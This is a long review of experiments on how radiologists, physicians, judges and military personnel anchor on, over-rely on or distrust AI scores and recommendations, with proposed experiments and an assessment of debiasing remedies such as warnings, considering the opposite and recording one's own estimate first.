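Clinicians also give a number more weight when they think it comes from a machine. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, 283 palliative-care clinicians estimated patients' chances of surviving two weeks and then received advice. They all received the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from another clinician. The first group gave it 0.12 more weight. That could be sensible, since a tested algorithm may well be more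 accurate than an unknown colleague.

### Advice that is wrong on purpose

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave 20 radiology residents some wrong estimates of cancer risk. They wrote two versions of each of 15 fictional breast-imaging reports. One version included an AI's risk estimate that fitted the findings, and the other included an estimate that differed by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw one randomly chosen version of every case and recommended what to do next.

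According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast images, and were shown suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

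| Participants | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Residents, early in training | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Residents, advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but very experienced radiologists still made many mistakes, while the AI caused almost none among the advanced residents. One reason may be that the residents read written findings instead of images, which made it easier to notice that the AI's number didn't fit. The advanced residents gave the wrong estimates a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the early-stage residents. However, each group had only 10 residents. A written interpretation also accompanied the number, so the number alone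 may not have caused the errors. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues had no group without an AI estimate, so some of the gap among early-stage residents could be help from the right numbers rather than harm from the wrong ones.

Training in using AI does not seem to be enough to prevent such errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians put the right diagnosis first 76 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent in the other group. If the errors reduced accuracy only in the three cases that contained them, they reduced it by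 almost 30 percentage points in those cases. The advice consisted of diagnoses, so this is evidence of automation bias and not of anchoring on a number.

### Is following the machine anchoring?

Collins's objection to the study by Rastogi and colleagues also applies to these results. For example, the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had good reason to trust the system because they had just seen it get 10 out of 10 mammograms right.

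Collins also questions how Rastogi and colleagues interpreted their first experiment, in which they reversed eight of the model's 36 predictions. The online workers had between 10 and 25 seconds to predict whether each student would pass, and those with more time disagreed with the reversed predictions more often. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that time reduces anchoring. Collins replies that the workers may have deferred to the model unless they spotted a clear reason not to, and that spotting one takes time. In that case, they would not have been adjusting away from an anchor.

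In the second experiment, every change that made workers less likely to follow the model's wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow its right ones. They relied on the model less but were no better at telling when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

Collins thinks people more often move too little toward a machine's answer than too much. In support, he cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 studies, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. He also reanalyzed data from an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which participants could adjust a model's forecasts. The adjustments did not affect accuracy in one group and reduced it in another.

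The GPs' results fit Collins's view well. The meta-analysis is less decisive, because a team can do worse than its better member by overruling the machine's right answers, by adopting its wrong ones when the person is the better of the two, or by doing both.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used AI in ordinary practice to look for pulmonary embolisms. Their disagreements with the AI fell sharply at first and then leveled off. The radiologists may have learned when to trust the AI or stopped checking it so carefully.

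### Evidence counted twice

Even people who give a machine's estimate modest weight can use it badly if they overlook where it came from. Suppose 10 percent of patients sent for a chest X-ray have pneumonia, and a certain shadow is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the probability of pneumonia at 50 percent. The radiologist then learns that a program also puts it at 50 percent.

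If the program had used only a blood test that the radiologist hadn't seen, its estimate would be new evidence as strong as the shadow, and the two together would justify a probability of 90 percent. But if the program used the same shadow, its estimate adds no evidence, and the probability is still 50 percent. A radiologist who goes up to 90 percent in that case has counted the shadow twice. Real programs fall somewhere in between, because they may detect things in the image that the radiologist missed.

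Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found double counting among 227 radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients, with or without an AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the average opinion of five specialists. Some radiologists read the same X-rays both with and without the AI, in varying order, a comparison that the pathology study lacked.

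The AI's assessments were closer to the specialists' than those of 78 percent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the gap between their answers and the AI's shrank by 18 percent, but on average they became no more accurate. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and fell when it gave an intermediate one. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI had not used, did improve accuracy.

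To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines both sources correctly. They used a formula that adds up evidence in the form of log-odds (the logarithm of the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent):

Final log-odds = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds from the radiologist's own reading

A perfect reasoner would have b, the weight on the AI's evidence, and d, the weight on the radiologist's own reading, both equal to 1, and would count as evidence from the AI only what it adds to that reading. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its evidence as entirely separate from their own, ignoring the overlap.

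In the pneumonia example, a radiologist with these weights would go from 50 to about 64 percent. This is much less than the jump to 90, but still a mistake if the program's estimate was based only on the same shadow. Double counting can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. An AI probability of 30 percent is higher than the average for most conditions, so a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence will become more suspicious. But a radiologist who has already seen the worrying features in the image should often become less suspicious after seeing such a middling figure. On average, radiologists raised their estimates when the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 percent, whereas correct reasoning would have lowered them.

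These results complicate Collins's conclusion that people should usually move further toward the machine. Agarwal's radiologists should generally have given the AI more weight, but in some cases they would have done better not to see it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* works out how the AI's effect depends on overlap when people ignore that overlap completely. With little overlap, the AI helps them. With moderate overlap, only a strong AI improves their decisions, and a weak one makes them worse. With a lot of overlap, it is better for either the person or the machine to decide alone.

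The specialists' average opinion can be wrong, and since they also worked from X-rays, they may have made some of the same errors as the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with several other standards, including one limited to cases in which the specialists clearly leaned one way.

### Risk scores in court

Before trial, American courts use risk scores to estimate how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or commit a crime if released. At sentencing or a parole hearing, the scores estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. A program usually calculates the score from facts such as the person's age and criminal record. Judges often know these facts too, so they can count them twice, once directly and once through the score.

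*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a randomized trial by Imai, Greiner and colleagues of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime on separate six-level scales, and includes a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. The judge then chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail.

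In preliminary data from the trial, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions. It seemed to make them more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with men rated as risky. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores and judges, also concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far, and finds large gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond.

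Judges could be anchoring on the score even if showing it to them has a small average effect. If high scores made judges stricter and low scores made them more lenient, the two effects could largely cancel out. The trial varied whether a judge saw the score but not the score itself, so it could not show how the same judge would have treated the same person given a different score.

Still, judges seem to respond less to risk scores than to prosecutors' demands, which had clear effects in the German experiments. This may be because a judge can adopt a demand for 34 months as the sentence, but has to work out what a risk level of 4 implies for bail before it can influence the decision. Judges may also have good reasons to depart from a score, since it leaves out other things they may care about, such as the hardship that jail would cause a defendant's family. The Dane County researchers suggest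 that the tool's recommendations may be too severe unless a community gives great weight to preventing missed court dates and new crimes.

### What a decisive experiment needs

To separate anchoring from sensible reliance, researchers would have to alter a machine's scores at random and tell people truthfully how accurate the altered scores are. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues assigned right and wrong numbers at random, but the residents had no track record to judge them by. Agarwal and colleagues used statistics to work out how a perfect reasoner would have used the AI, but they didn't alter its probabilities.

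A better experiment might use past patients whose diagnoses are now certain. Radiologists would first estimate each patient's risk alone, so the researchers could measure their errors and how much those errors overlap with the machine's. The researchers would then add a random amount to each of the machine's scores, so one radiologist might see 35 percent and another 55 percent for the same patient. Before the test, both would practice with similar scores and learn the right answer each time.

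The 20-point difference between the two scores carries no information about the patient. But the radiologists can't tell which part of a score is random, so even a perfect reasoner would give the random part the same weight as the rest. If the altered scores deserve a weight of 0.3, the two radiologists' answers should differ by 6 points on average. A difference of 12 points would mean that they gave the scores twice the weight they deserved, and a difference of 3 points would mean half.

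The researchers should also vary the size of the random amounts between groups. If people move as far toward an inaccurate score as toward an accurate one, they are responding to the presence of a number regardless of its accuracy. For comparison, another group should see numbers they know to be completely random.

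## Experiments with military personnel given machine recommendations

Military decision-support systems can show a commander a label, a number or a list of targets. The Australian Army Research Centre describes one of the simpler kinds, vision software that finds objects on a screen and labels each one "building", "vehicle" or "person". The US military's Maven Smart System combines computer vision with other data to identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that in the war with Iran, Maven reportedly gave commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days.

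### Scores, cutoffs and the time spent on each target

Press reports about Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, describe something very close to a threat score. Fortune (2024) relays an account from unnamed sources, which it could not verify, that Lavender rated people from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. A separate report in the NZ Herald describes a percentage score. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

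Someone has to choose a cutoff to turn scores into a list of targets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defense think tank, says the Israeli military "likely has a threshold" for strikes, but this is an inference rather than a documented fact. The cutoff can greatly affect how many people are misidentified. Suppose 1,000 people score above 90 and the system identifies 95 percent of them correctly, while another 2,000 score between 80 and 90 and it identifies 85 percent correctly. Lowering the cutoff from 90 to 80 triples the list but increases the number of misidentified people sevenfold, from 50 to 350.

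This can happen without any anchoring, because the cutoff determines whom the reviewers consider. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) makes a similar argument about software that highlights one building on a crowded targeting screen. A commander might judge that building independently and still never consider the others. Talbert offers no data on how often this happens.

Accounts differ on how long reviewers spent on each target. Longreads (2024) quotes the investigation that first described Lavender, in which one source reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on a target, just to make sure it was male. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), an opinionated analysis, refers more generally to targets "approved in seconds". Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such quick decisions were probably wrong, and that the military's use of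 Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept.

Other accounts describe several rounds of review. The NZ Herald reports that an analyst vets each recommendation before a senior officer adds it to the list of approved targets. The documentary *NAZA* renewed the dispute in September 2026 with testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). An Israeli military official replied that targeting has seven stages and that the people in the film had worked only in the first, according to i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026).

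These accounts could all be partly true, since one stage of review could take 20 seconds and another longer. Ben Daniel cites the army's figure of 15,000 targets attacked in 35 days, or about 430 a day, but we can't calculate the time spent on each without knowing how many people were reviewing them. Seven stages of review would give less protection if every reviewer could see the score and the earlier approvals, because each might then anchor on the same number.

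### West Point cadets and a friendly or enemy aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, responded to advice. Each cadet classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, the cadet then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, along with a reminder of their own answer, which they could keep or change. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether its source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

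They compared the cadets with 702 civilians who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians came from nine countries, were no older than 25 and had attended university. The main results cover the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
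| Counted as rejecting the AI's correct answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted probability of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because their totals seem to include rounds where the advice was right. The AI gave advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, so the cadets should have received it in about 524 of their easier rounds and the civilians in about 1,560, which is close to the totals in the table. The adjusted estimates use only the 870 rounds with wrong advice. They also account for age, sex, accuracy in practice rounds, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Their 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians.

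The figures of about 45 percent are more misleading. If half of the AI's advice was right, cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds, and 229 rejections would be a rejection rate of 89 percent. Someone who answers "friendly" or "enemy" can only reject correct advice by sticking to a wrong answer, and cadets were right 77 percent of the time in practice. The rate is apparently this high because Kahn and colleagues defined following advice as switching to it. A cadet who gave the right answer, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

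The experiment doesn't show that either group rejected correct advice nearly half the time, or that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias. A fair measure of how often people rejected correct advice would count only the rounds in which that advice contradicted a wrong first answer.

### Why the cadets made fewer errors

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI protected the cadets, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets did switch nearly twice as often when told that the source had been extensively tested, but whether the source was an AI or a person made no significant difference. This is a sensible way to treat advice, although "extensive testing" doesn't specify how accurate the source is.

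The cadets may also have switched less often because they were better at the task. Civilians were right only 52 percent of the time in practice, about the rate expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow almost any advice, so the civilians' higher rate of switching may have been partly justified. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice accuracy, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

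The groups also differed in timing, since the civilians took part before ChatGPT had made AI familiar to most people and the cadets took part afterward. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. However, deciding whether to trust an AI might depend on it. The cadets were also volunteers who earned a small amount of course credit, and 45 percent of those invited took part. Horowitz himself warns, in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

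### What the cadets' answers reveal about anchoring

The West Point experiment tested labels rather than numbers, so it can't show how far a score moves an officer's estimate. The source's reliability was also described in a sentence rather than given as a percentage.

The order of events also differed from that in most command centers. Cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and the screen then reminded them of that answer. Their own answer may have anchored them and made them less likely to switch. An officer who first sees an aircraft already labeled "hostile" has no earlier answer to defend and might be influenced more.

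Some of the switches could also have been second thoughts unrelated to the AI. There were only two possible answers, so any cadet who changed an answer after seeing contrary advice ended up agreeing with it. Participants in the control condition, who received no advice, had no chance to revise their answers, so the experiment could not measure how often people change their minds without advice. The trial with pathologists had a similar weakness.

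Because the researchers chose the labels at random, the labels' influence can still be roughly estimated. If half of the advice was right, wrong advice turned a correct answer into an error in about 8 percent of the cadets' rounds, and right advice corrected an error in about 11 percent. The AI's label would then have changed the share of correct final answers by at most about 19 percentage points. The same calculation for civilians gives about 28 points. These are upper limits because they ignore people who abandoned an answer that the AI agreed with.

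That is a substantial influence for advice that was right only half the time, but participants didn't know how poor it was. As in the studies Collins criticized, people who reasonably expected good advice would have followed some of it. The clearest errors are the ones participants made when they could see that the AI was wrong. These are evidence of automation bias, whether or not anchoring caused them.

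The harder rounds would be more informative about anchoring. In some of them, the researchers hid one of the three features, so participants could not always work out the right answer. Kahn and colleagues excluded these rounds from their analysis of errors because participants could not be blamed for failing to check the advice. But an officer with an ambiguous radar picture is in much the same position, and anchoring should be strongest in that situation.

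### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, examined decisions about whether to attack, whereas the cadets only had to identify an aircraft. The researchers built a detailed replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property).

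*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarizes what appears to be the same study, which Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system.

This gap shrank when participants received more information. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, the second experiment added three pieces of source data to each scenario. According to the abstract, such explanations reduced the aversion, while Shereshevsky writes that more detail "eliminated the gap". The abstract's wording is safer, because a difference too small to detect may still exist. If the two experiments also had different participants, that could explain part of the change.

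Greater willingness to approve the machine's recommendations is an improvement only if the recommendations are good. Showing an officer three facts that support a strike could help the officer notice a mistake, but it could also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. If the selective accessibility theory is right, listing these facts could strengthen anchoring, because the officer would not have to recall them.

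### Algorithm aversion does not rule out anchoring

The Israeli study does not seem to have shown some participants a higher score than others, which it would need to do to measure an anchoring effect. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, lists the same three researchers and describes a comparison between intelligence from an AI and from human analysts. The abstract and Shereshevsky's summary add two more factors, the level of collateral damage and the amount of information, but neither mentions varying a score.

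People can distrust a machine and still anchor on its numbers. Suppose officers approve 30 percent of strikes when an AI scores the target at 40, and 50 percent when it scores the same target at 80. When a human analyst gives those scores, they approve 40 and 60 percent. The officers are averse to the AI, since they approve 10 percentage points fewer strikes at either score. But the higher score raises their approval rate by 20 points whether it comes from the AI or the analyst.

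Shereshevsky also reports no evidence of automation bias, and objects that legal scholars often assume it without testing for it. He is right that they need evidence, but approving fewer strikes on an AI's advice than on an analyst's does not show that people use the AI's advice well, because they might trust both too much. The West Point experiment was a better test, because it included advice that participants could see was wrong.

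Collateral damage might also affect the decision without changing anyone's opinion of the target. An officer who thinks a person is 80 percent likely to be a militant could approve a strike on an empty road and refuse one on an apartment building. That alone would not explain why the source mattered more when the expected harm was high. Officers might demand more certainty in such cases and think a human analyst is better able to provide it, or they might want someone to share the responsibility.

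The finding of aversion seems to conflict with reports that reviewers in Gaza acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, but the reviewers' behavior may have had little to do with their own trust in the machine. According to the investigation that Longreads quotes, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures call for more trust in an AI than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organization rather than with an individual's automation bias. Participants in an experiment, by contrast, are free to refuse the machine's recommendations and know that researchers are watching.

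### What officers think of AI

Surveys suggest that many military personnel are wary of AI. The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, describes an experiment in which US officers each read nine randomly varied scenarios about AI-enabled military technology and rated their trust in it. The scenarios were set in a war with an opponent about as strong as the United States. Overall, the officers questioned the merits of working with machines in such a war.

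Wariness of this kind poorly predicts how officers would use a score. In the West Point experiment, general trust in AI did not significantly predict who followed its wrong advice. More cadets than civilians found AI exciting, but the cadets were less inclined to think it more accurate than people. A single trust rating would miss this distinction. The real estate agents who denied using the list price are another reason not to rely on professionals' self-reports.

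The Australian Army Research Centre reports experiments in which information from an AI did not detectably improve or worsen participants' decisions. The researchers suggest that this was because participants were confident in what they could see for themselves. They warn against concluding that AI would have no effect on a real battlefield. Their explanation fits the adjustment and noise accounts of anchoring. A commander who sees a distant aircraft only as a symbol on a screen has much less direct evidence to rely on.

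### The missing experiment

Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. There is even less evidence on anchoring. No one appears to have randomly varied a machine's threat score and measured the effect on serving officers' judgments. The Patriot experiments varied the order of cues, the West Point experiment varied a label, and the Israeli study varied the source of the information.

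An experiment to fill this gap could use recordings of aircraft from military exercises, because researchers know what those aircraft were, whereas they may never learn whether a person on a target list was a militant. Officers would estimate the probability that each aircraft is hostile, since a general rating of danger has no correct answer. The researchers would randomly either raise or lower each machine score by 10 points and tell the officers truthfully how accurate the altered scores are, as in the test proposed for radiologists.

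The experiment would have three groups of officers. The first would see the score from the start, as on a real display. The second would give an estimate before seeing the score, as the cadets did. Comparing these two groups would show whether committing to an answer changes the score's influence. The third would see no score, to show how accurate officers are on their own.

Within each group, officers would have 15 seconds for some aircraft and two minutes for others, chosen at random. In the West Point experiment, the later rounds were harder in other ways too, so the effect of time is difficult to isolate. Officers would also choose to warn each aircraft, fire or wait. An altered score might change the estimate without changing this choice, as happened with the physicians who judged a possible embolism.

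The experiment would be feasible with a realistic number of officers. Suppose officers should give the score a weight of 0.4. Two versions of a score that differ by 20 points should then lead to estimates 8 points apart. If the actual difference is 12 points, and estimates for the same aircraft typically vary by 20 points, the researchers would need about 800 estimates for an 80 percent chance of detecting the extra 4 points. Twenty officers could provide these by judging 40 aircraft each. Detecting that time pressure widens the difference by another 4 points would take about four times as many estimates, or 80 officers. The real numbers would be somewhat higher because some officers anchor more than others, and each group that sees a score would need its own officers.

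Most of the aircraft should be friendly, as they are in ordinary operations. If half were hostile, officers might learn to trust high scores that would mostly be false alarms at sea. The researchers could measure anchoring using only the friendly aircraft, because the random 10 points should shift officers' estimates for those too. They would still need a larger archive with enough hostile aircraft to measure the machine's accuracy.

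## Tests of ways to reduce anchoring

Researchers usually test a remedy for anchoring with a misleading anchor, so anything that makes people rely on the anchor less looks like an improvement. But a machine's score is often right, and a remedy that leads officers to ignore it could do more harm than good. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pooled earlier studies and found smaller anchoring effects in those that tried to counteract the bias, but its average combines very different remedies.

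### Warnings

Wilson and colleagues tested warnings on 408 students who knew little about the number of physicians in the local phone book. The students copied down an ID number, compared it with the number of physicians, and then estimated the number of physicians. Most also read a warning that a number in their heads could affect their answers and a request not to let this happen. Some versions of the warning included the fact that large numbers raise estimates, and others included the false claim that large numbers lower them. One group got the warning only after answering and could then change their answers.

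No version removed the effect. Students who saw no anchor estimated 219 on average. Those who learned the true direction of the bias before making the comparison averaged between 487 and 539, and those who read the false direction averaged 641. The students therefore seem to have tried to correct their answers but corrected them far too little. Even those who said the anchor had not affected them averaged 365.

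People can learn the direction of a bias from a warning, but not its size. An officer with a threat score has a harder problem than these students, because the officer should give the score some weight and has to work out how much.

Epley and Gilovich reported in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005) that warnings help when people supply their own anchor, as someone estimating when vodka freezes may do by starting from the freezing point of water. Their experiment on warnings had only 48 participants. Smith and Norris repeated it three times, with 599 people in total, in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors* (2019). The warning slightly increased adjustment in one study, made no difference in another and reduced adjustment in the third. Replications by Röseler and colleagues also found no benefit, and FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment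 Heuristic* lists another failed test by Kroworsch and colleagues. Even the original result would give little reason to put a warning on officers' screens, because officers don't supply the machine's score.

### Considering the opposite

If anchors bring to mind facts that fit them, thinking of facts that don't fit should help. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested this on 60 car mechanics and dealers, most of whom had more than 10 years' experience. An experimenter brought a dented ten-year-old Opel to their workplaces and asked whether it was worth repairing. He mentioned that he thought the car should sell for 2,800 or 5,000 German marks, and asked whether that was too high or too low. With half of the experts, he added that a friend thought the figure was wrong, and asked what argued against it. The experts then valued the car:

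| | Average valuation, no reasons | Average valuation after giving reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested price of 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Suggested price of 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| Anchoring index | 0.47 | 0.16 |

Giving reasons removed about two-thirds of the effect and brought both averages closer to 3,300 marks, the price an independent expert thought a dealer would pay for the car.

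The friend's opinion may itself explain some of this result. An expert who hears that someone else finds 5,000 marks too high might lower the valuation without thinking of any reasons, and no group heard the friend's opinion without also having to argue against the price. Mussweiler and colleagues point out that experts who gave more reasons against the high price valued the car lower. But this correlation was weak, and experts who already thought the car was worth little would also have found more reasons.

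A second experiment avoided the problem by using anchors of 20 and 80 percent that students believed were random. The 31 students estimated the chances of two political events, and most of them first listed three arguments for or against each event. Arguments for an event raised estimates and arguments against it lowered them, whichever anchor the student had seen, but listing arguments did not significantly reduce the gap between estimates made after the low and high anchors.

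Arguing against an anchor therefore seems to push estimates in the opposite direction, and can push them too far. Students who saw 80 percent and argued against the event gave lower estimates than students who saw 20 percent and argued for it. Each of these groups had only 10 people, so the reversal may be due to chance. But if it is real, an officer who lists reasons to doubt an accurate score of 90 could give a rating that is too low. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that the method can make an accurate judgment worse.

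The officer could list reasons both for and against the score. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which involves something similar, had no clear benefit for analysts.

### Writing reasons

Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, asked whether Chinese judges are less biased if they write down their reasons before deciding. In the version of the study in Liu's dissertation, 145 judges read about a woman who chased three robbers in her car and hit their motorcycle, killing one of them. The judges had to decide whether this was self-defense or manslaughter. Some also read that the woman was an official and that the stolen money was a bribe, facts that had no legal bearing on the question.

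| Procedure | Average sentence, ordinary woman | Average sentence, corrupt official | Average time taken | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 206 seconds | 72% |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 322 seconds | 64% |
| Wait one minute first | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 284 seconds | 66% |

Writing reasons cut the effect of the bribe from 1.3 years to about four months, and waiting a minute worked equally well. Neither reduction was statistically significant at the usual level, so the experiment needs repeating.

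All the judges also sentenced a thief, and some learned that the thief had an earlier conviction, which Chinese law treats as a reason for a longer sentence. The conviction added about a year to the sentence under all three procedures. This is encouraging, because a good remedy should reduce the influence of irrelevant information but not of relevant information. Few tests of remedies for anchoring have checked for both.

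However, Liu studied judges' feelings about a defendant, not anchoring, and notes that no one has tested whether writing reasons reduces anchoring in judges. It might not, because a judge can explain why a crime is serious much more easily than why it deserves 34 months rather than 28. The closest evidence on anchoring comes from the study by Earley and colleagues, in which auditors were less influenced by management's label when they had to write down how likely and how large the problem's effect was, and so had to justify the quantities that determined their answer.

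Liu also found that having someone else write the reasons for a decision, as judges do when clerks draft their opinions, made biases stronger. Software that writes an officer's justification for accepting a threat score might have the same effect.

### Training

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested training funded by an American intelligence research agency. In the experiment on anchoring, 238 people in Pittsburgh either played a detective game for about an hour or watched a 30-minute video. Both the game and the video taught them about anchoring and two other biases, and suggested remedies such as considering other anchors. The game also gave players feedback on their own mistakes.

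Anchoring fell by 0.70 standard deviations after the game and 0.80 after the video. Twelve weeks later, 192 of the participants took another test online, and the reductions were still 0.63 and 0.66. Feedback and practice made the game more effective against the other biases, but not against anchoring.

Three problems weaken these results. The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking a similar test again. The anchoring questions also did not measure a single tendency well. Their internal consistency was between 0.52 and 0.62, where 1 would mean the questions agreed perfectly. Finally, people may have learned only to recognize the kind of quiz question that contains an anchor, which may not help them notice an anchor in a threat display.

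Sellier and colleagues (2019) came closer to measuring what people do when they don't expect a test, by giving business students a similar game and an unannounced business case in one of their courses. Trained students were 19 percent less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed their initial hypothesis. The game targeted confirmation bias, though, so a comparable test for anchoring is still missing.

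### Recording one's own estimate first

If experts write down an estimate before seeing the machine's, they can't anchor on the machine's in that first estimate. The best evidence that this helps comes from a study by Pike and colleagues, in which auditors found a planted error far more often when they made their prediction before seeing the client's figure.

In an early test with AI, Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in animal X-rays (*Who Goes First?*, 2022). Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others had to record a provisional answer before seeing them. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

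The experts may therefore have exchanged one anchor for another. Suppose an officer would rate an aircraft 50 without help, the machine's score is 70, and that score should get a weight of 0.4. The best final rating is then 58. An officer who sees the score first might settle on 62, and one who has already committed to 50 might move only to 54. Both are 4 points off. Recording an estimate first helps only if the officer's attachment to it distorts the final rating less than seeing the machine's score first would have.

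The reluctance to consult a colleague is another drawback, because disagreement between an expert and a machine is a sign that one of them is wrong.

A procedure that makes people address the disagreement might reduce this problem. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, designed one for a randomized trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each diagnose the case independently. The AI then writes a synthesis that lists where they agree and disagree and comments on each point. Some clinicians received the AI's opinion before giving their own, and others received it afterward. The synthesis gives clinicians a reason to reconsider their first answer, but it also gives the AI a second chance to persuade them. Because both groups received a synthesis, the trial can't show what effect the order would have without one.

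Even if an early estimate makes the officer stubborn, it records what the officer thought before seeing the score. Someone else, or a simple formula, can then combine the estimate and the score with the right weights.

### Withholding the score or showing how accurate it is

Withholding the score altogether prevents anchoring on it but also loses the information it contains. In the example, suppose that the officer's own error has a variance of 100 and the score's error has a variance of 150, and that the two errors are unrelated. If the officer gives the score a weight of w, the final rating has an error variance of:

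(1 − w)² × 100 + w² × 150

Without the score, w is 0 and the variance is 100. The variance falls to 60 at the correct weight of 0.4 and returns to 100 at 0.8, twice the correct weight. The same holds for any variances, so withholding a score makes ratings more accurate only if people would otherwise move more than twice as far toward it as they should.

By this standard, hiding QCancer from general practitioners would have been a mistake, because they gave it too little weight. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study were no more accurate on average when they saw the AI's probabilities, so hiding the probabilities would not have lowered their average accuracy. Intermediate probabilities made them less accurate, so a display could show only the confident predictions. But users would soon learn that a blank means an intermediate score, and some might take it to mean that nothing is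 wrong.

Giving an error rate with the score should help people weight it properly, but results so far are mixed. Reading about QCancer's accuracy made no clear difference to general practitioners, while the West Point cadets did respond to how well tested the source was. In the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, as Collins describes it, one change was to show online workers whether the AI's confidence in each prediction was high or low, and to give them 25 seconds for the low-confidence cases and 10 for the rest. Like the other changes, this hardly affected overall accuracy.

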